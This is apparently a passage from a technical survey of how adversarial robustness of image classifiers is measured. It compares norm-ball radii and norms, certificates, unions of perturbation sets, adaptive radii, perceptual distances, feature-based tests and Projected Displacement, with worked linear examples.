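No single norm and radius ranks classifiers reliably, so researchers should report accuracy over a range of radii and in several norms. Norm balls still leave out rotations, blur and other changes that leave the correct label unchanged, and many real attackers have no reason to stay inside a ball. Each proposed replacement fixes some of these faults, but needs extra information about the task or makes robustness harder to prove.

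### Rankings that depend on the radius

Leaderboards usually rank classifiers by their accuracy under attack at one radius. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) checked how stable such rankings are. They attacked 20 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network. When they ran AutoAttack at ten radii, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

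Some of these changes in rank are between networks with similar scores. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks have an accuracy between 58% and 71%, so a small difference in accuracy can move a network several places. But larger gaps also reverse. One network trained against ℓ∞ changes has 70.3% accuracy at that radius, and another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes has 58.9%, but the second network is more accurate at larger radii.

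Scionis and colleagues therefore estimate the whole robustness curve. For each image, they run several attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, and they keep the smallest change found. More searching can only lower the curve, because a new change replaces the old one only if it is smaller. If a quick search puts a new network's curve below an older network's final curve, a tester can reject the new network without searching further.

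To rank networks without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under the networks' curves. Their Defense Optimality Index divides a network's area by that of a hypothetical network that matches the best result of any tested network on each image. On ImageNet, the network with the highest accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 ranks fourth on this index. But the area can hide large differences between curves. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose order reverses have nearly equal ℓ2 indices, 59.5% and 60.4%, although one is far better at small radii and the other at large ones. The curves are more useful than the index to anyone who knows which radii matter.

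### Robustness in one norm and not in another

Changing the norm can alter the verdict even more than changing the radius. These are the accuracies of four of the CIFAR-10 networks under Scionis and colleagues' strongest combination of attacks:

| Training against | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ2 changes | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
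| ℓ1 changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The ℓ∞ network is the most robust of the four to ℓ∞ attacks but has almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks. If an attacker can choose the norm separately for each image, a network's accuracy is at most the lowest figure in its row. This limit is higher for the ℓ2 network than for any of the others, including the one trained on all three norms, but the networks may also differ in architecture and training data.

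In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10. Compared with their accuracy in ℓ∞ alone, their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The worst norm was ℓ1 for the four networks that the paper profiles. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst norm, but the results section gives 11.2 points.

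The size of such a drop depends on the radii, and the drop would disappear with a small enough ℓ1 radius. Talluri tried ℓ1 radii of up to 10. In Scionis and colleagues' test, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks scored between 36 and 59 points lower at an ℓ1 radius of 12 than in ℓ∞, excluding one that scored zero in both.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate how far a certificate in one norm carries over to another. For inputs with d coordinates, an ℓp certificate of radius r also covers every change with an ℓq size of up to

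r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

and it need not cover anything larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, or just over two brightness steps. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ1 radius of only 8/255, about 380 times smaller than 12. A linear rule that uses a single feature reaches this second limit exactly, because its robust radius is the same in every norm.

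Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of 2, for example, means little by itself, because a dataset may contain many other inputs within that distance or none. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula makes the exact curve easy to calculate in any norm, so there is no reason to report it for only one.

### Changes that keep the label but leave the ball

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes what people see, but it moves every edge, which changes many pixels by a large amount. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) defines a separate attack in which the adversary chooses a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that when every image in the CIFAR-10 test set was scaled, rotated and shifted, none of the results lay within the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius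 of the original.

Changes in lighting can also move an image outside the usual balls. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 5.5 in ℓ2 and 307 in ℓ1. The usual radii for these norms are 0.031, 0.5 and 12.

A larger ball would include these changes, but it would also include changes that alter the class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* applied 30 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and compression, to 5,000 ImageNet images at five strengths each. In ℓ∞, many corruptions that keep the label were as large as the difference between two images of different classes, so no ℓ∞ radius could include those corruptions and exclude changes of class.

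Networks do fail on such changes. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shifted images by one pixel, so that one column of pixels disappeared and a new one appeared on the other side. In a nearest-neighbour test of DINOv2, a large vision model, the result stayed the same after a shift less than 85% of the time, and fewer than 63% of images kept the same result under every allowed shift. A network whose design guarantees the same answer when shifted pixels wrap around to the opposite edge was also far from robust, because real shifts bring in new pixels.

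*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on norm balls despite these gaps. Researchers have adapted methods designed for norm balls to changes such as rotation, where the allowed angles form a ball (an interval around zero) even though the rotated images do not. This works when a few numbers describe the change.

The worst rotation for a linear classifier has no dual-norm formula, because the pixels do not depend linearly on the angle. There are only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, so a tester can try a fine grid of values, but this does not prove that the classifier is robust to the values in between.

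### Attackers who need not stay close

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that most papers on defences against small changes study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In one of its examples, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers tolerate these obvious changes because they want to see the match, so a classifier that withstands every small change could still miss the stream.

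The definition also assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary input. This makes little sense for someone who disguises their face before approaching a camera, since the defender never sees the undisguised face. The paper exempts some earlier work on spam, where a limit on the number of changes had a realistic justification. It also accepts studying small changes for other purposes, such as understanding how networks generalise.

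Cullen and colleagues raise the related objection that a certificate does not show that the answer is correct or that nobody has already altered the input, so adversarial examples can have certificates too. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users.

Their conclusion that one cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether an input has been attacked is too strong if the attacker's limit ε is known. If an attack of size at most ε changed the answer, the original input lies within ε of the altered one and has a different answer, so the altered input's robust radius is at most ε. For example, moving the input from 0.7 to 0.6 crosses the one-feature rule's boundary at 0.6946. The new input has a valid certificate of up to 0.0946, slightly less than the attacker's change of 0.1. A certificate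 larger than ε therefore proves that no such attack changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. Their conclusion does hold when ε is unknown, as in the streaming example.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards, but acknowledge that the effect of such wording on users still needs study.

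### Unions of balls

The simplest extension is to allow any change that lies in at least one of several sets, each containing one type of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the error for such a union as the share of inputs that at least one allowed change causes the classifier to get wrong. This error can be high even when the error for each type is low, because different inputs may fail under different types. Combining two classifiers, each robust to one type, may produce a classifier that is robust to neither.

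For some data, no classifier can do well on the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, an ℓ1 change of size 2 can reverse the one strong feature, and an ℓ∞ change of twice the size of the weak features' mean can give them the other class's distribution. Suppose the attacker shifts the weak features of inputs from class +1 and reverses the strong feature of inputs from class −1. The altered inputs of both classes then have the same distribution, so any answer that is correct for one class is wrong for the other. Since the same argument works with the classes swapped, the average of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robust errors is at least 50% for every classifier, which is the error of always giving the same answer.

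Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. Robustness in a norm ball therefore does not always help against other changes, and can conflict with robustness to them. Both limits depend partly on the choice of sets, since the union allows changes after which nobody could recover the original label.

One way to train a network against several types of attack is to apply all of them to each training example and train on the most damaging result. In experiments, this usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error against each type, compared with training against that type alone. On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had only about 50% robust accuracy. It had learned during training to mislead gradient-based attacks, so it seemed robust until it was tested with attacks that do not use the gradient.

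The linear case keeps its closed form. With radii ε₁ and ε₂ in two norms, the largest fall in the score is

max(ε₁‖w‖*₁, ε₂‖w‖*₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two norms. For the rule with weights (3, −4) and b = 10, the score at the input (1, 2) is 5. ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.6 lower it by at most 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and ℓ1 changes of up to 1.2 lower it by at most 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. The rule therefore withstands both types.

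An attacker might also mix the two, for example by using half of each budget. This lowers the linear score by at most 4.5, the average of the drops the two attacks cause separately, so mixing norm-bounded changes gains nothing over the stronger attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for every linear classifier. They also show that mixing an ℓ∞ change with a rotation or shift can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved much like linear classifiers under mixtures of norm-bounded attacks, but mixtures with rotations lowered accuracy further.

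### Radii that adapt to the data

Chowdhury and Urner keep the ball but let its radius vary. For a training example x, let s(x) be its distance to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must assign x's label throughout a ball of radius c·s(x) around x. If c is at most ½, balls around examples with different labels do not overlap, so the requirements never conflict.

Their illustration has four points in two dimensions, with (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The two points on the left are 0.2 apart, so a fixed radius cannot exceed 0.1 without causing a conflict. The horizontal boundary x₂ = 1 satisfies a radius of 0.1, but it passes within 0.1 of (1, 0.9), although the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. With c = ½, the radii are 0.1 for the two points on the left and 0.55 for the two on the right, and the horizontal boundary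 fails because it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9).

For a linear classifier, the worst change still has a closed form, and only the radius differs between inputs. An example with label y meets the requirement if

y·f(x) > c·s(x)·‖w‖*.

But a linear rule that satisfies every requirement may not exist. In the four-point example with c = ½, the two balls on the left touch, and the only straight line between them is horizontal. A nearest-neighbour boundary satisfies all four requirements because it can bend. With c = 0.45, a straight line from (−1, 1) to (1, 1.45) also satisfies them.

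The main weakness is that s(x) depends on the sample. The ideal radius is the distance to the boundary of a most accurate classifier, but nobody knows that boundary, and the nearest example of another class may lie well beyond it. With c = ½, every MNIST training digit gets an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.37 or more, yet people gave a different label to some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within a radius of 0.3. An adaptive radius therefore prevents contradictions between training examples, but a ball can still contain inputs that should have a different label from its center. A single wrong label can also make the radii of all the examples near it too small.

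Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour rule trained on points drawn from such balls can still reach any desired accuracy if every input has a definite label. Their bound on the number of examples grows at least exponentially with the number of features. Their experiments use only small synthetic datasets.

### Learned perceptual distances

Another option is to measure changes roughly as people perceive them. A learned perceptual distance compares a neural network's internal representations of two images. DreamSim, a leading example, was also trained on a large collection of human judgements about which images look alike. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, DreamSim separated most label-preserving corruptions from changes that alter the class, which ℓ∞ could not do.

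But a neural network computes the distance, so an attacker can fool that network as well as the classifier, and the same paper cites successful attacks on such distances. An attacker could look for a visible change that the network measures as small. A classifier that passes a test based on this distance might then have learned to ignore something people can see. The method also requires human judgements of similarity, which are hard to collect for data that people cannot easily compare.

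Under a perceptual distance, the worst change has no closed form even for a linear classifier. The changes within a given distance form an irregular, non-convex set, and even finding the allowed change closest to a given one requires approximation. A search for the worst change may therefore miss it.

### Changes to named features

Instead of limiting the size of a change, one can state what may change. Let N be the classifier, F a list of features and Δ(x, f) the input x with feature f altered. The classifier is robust to these features if

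N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every input x and every f in F.

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from earlier work that tested one feature at a time, such as the stroke thickness of a handwritten digit. Its method explores a hierarchy of features that should not affect a stated requirement. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane. The method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw a road scene with a different vehicle in front. It then uses a second model, which answers questions about images, to look for what the failures have in common, and concentrates the next round on those features.

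Changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently caused failures, as did replacing it with a truck. Teal was not on the original list. In a second case, a network trained to find large rocks in images from Mars missed them when the generator added a dust storm, which did not appear in the available data.

These failures are easier to understand than a pattern of pixel noise, but the test depends on the generator altering only the chosen feature. If it also moves the vehicle, the correct answer may change. The method also searches only the features it is given or discovers, and it cannot prove that no failures exist.

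For a linear classifier, whether the dual-norm formula still applies depends on the feature. If altering a feature adds a fixed pattern v to the input, multiplied by a number between −a and a, then the score falls by at most a|w·v|. With several such patterns as the columns of a matrix V and a limit ε on the size of the multipliers, the largest fall is ε‖Vᵀw‖*, which is the dual-norm formula with Vᵀw in place of w. Brightness is such a feature, because changing it adds the same amount to every coordinate. For the weights (3, −4), brightening by t changes the score by 3t − 4t = −t. Reaching the boundary from the input (1, 2) therefore takes a brightness change of 5, compared with 5/7 for an unrestricted ℓ∞ change. Stroke thickness has no such formula, because the pixels that change depend on the shape of the digit.

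### Projected Displacement

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes Projected Displacement (PD), which measures how far a change moves an input towards known examples of other classes. Let x̃ be a training example whose label differs from that of x, and let u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂ be the direction from x to x̃. The threat of a change δ is

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ·u, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂).

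The numerator is the distance that δ covers in the direction u, or zero if δ points away from x̃. The paper sets β = ½, so the threat is 1 halfway to x̃ and 2 at x̃. A change therefore has a threat of at most 1 exactly when the new input is at least as close to x as to any of the examples x̃.

Take the input (1, 2) again, and suppose the other class has two training examples, (−3, 2) and (1, 5). They lie at distances 4 and 3, in the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1). For a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂), the threat is the largest of −δ₁/2, δ₂/1.5 and 0:

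| Change | ℓ2 size | PD threat |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| (−2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1 |

Two opposite changes of the same size can thus have very different threats, which is impossible under a norm.

For the linear rule with weights (3, −4) and b = 10, the changes with a threat of at most 1 are those with δ₁ ≥ −2 and δ₂ ≤ 1.5. The score changes by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, which is lowest at the corner (−2, 1.5). There the score falls by 12, from 5 to −7, so the rule is not robust at threat 1. The largest fall is proportional to the limit on the threat, so the smallest threat that reaches the boundary is 5/12 ≈ 0.42.

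In general, PD limits δ through a list of linear inequalities, one for each example x̃. Finding the worst change to a linear score is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly and efficiently. The answer has no ready-made formula like the dual norm, and it may be infinite. For example, with weights (−3, −4), an attacker could lower the score without limit by increasing δ₁ while the threat stays at zero.

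The result also depends heavily on the training data. Without the example at (1, 5), the change (0, 3) would have a threat of 0 instead of 2, even if the true label at (1, 5) stayed the same. On ImageNet, the paper uses 50 representative examples from each class, which gives 49,950 directions for each image. An image with 150,528 colour values therefore has at least 100,578 independent directions in which PD is 0, and only the legal pixel range limits how far an attacker can go in them. PD is too permissive to be the only limit on an attacker in such a space.

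An exact version of PD replaces the training examples with the true distance to another class in every direction. The true rule is then robust at threat 1 for every input, so robustness never requires a wrong answer. But computing this version requires the true rule, as Tramèr and colleagues' lemma on aligned distances would suggest.

Using only training data, with no pretrained network or human judgements, PD separated most label-preserving corruptions from changes of class about as well as DreamSim. It can also use extra information. If someone marks the object in an image, a version of PD ignores changes to the background. Another version treats confusing a foxhound with a fire truck as more serious than confusing it with a wolfhound.

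The paper also tested six ImageNet networks from RobustBench against ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, with and without a limit on PD. The limit raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the worst, which overtook one of the others. A rise was expected, since removing some of the attacker's options cannot lower robust accuracy. The figures with the limit may also be too high, because the test ran AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ ball and then moved each result into the smaller set instead of searching that set directly.
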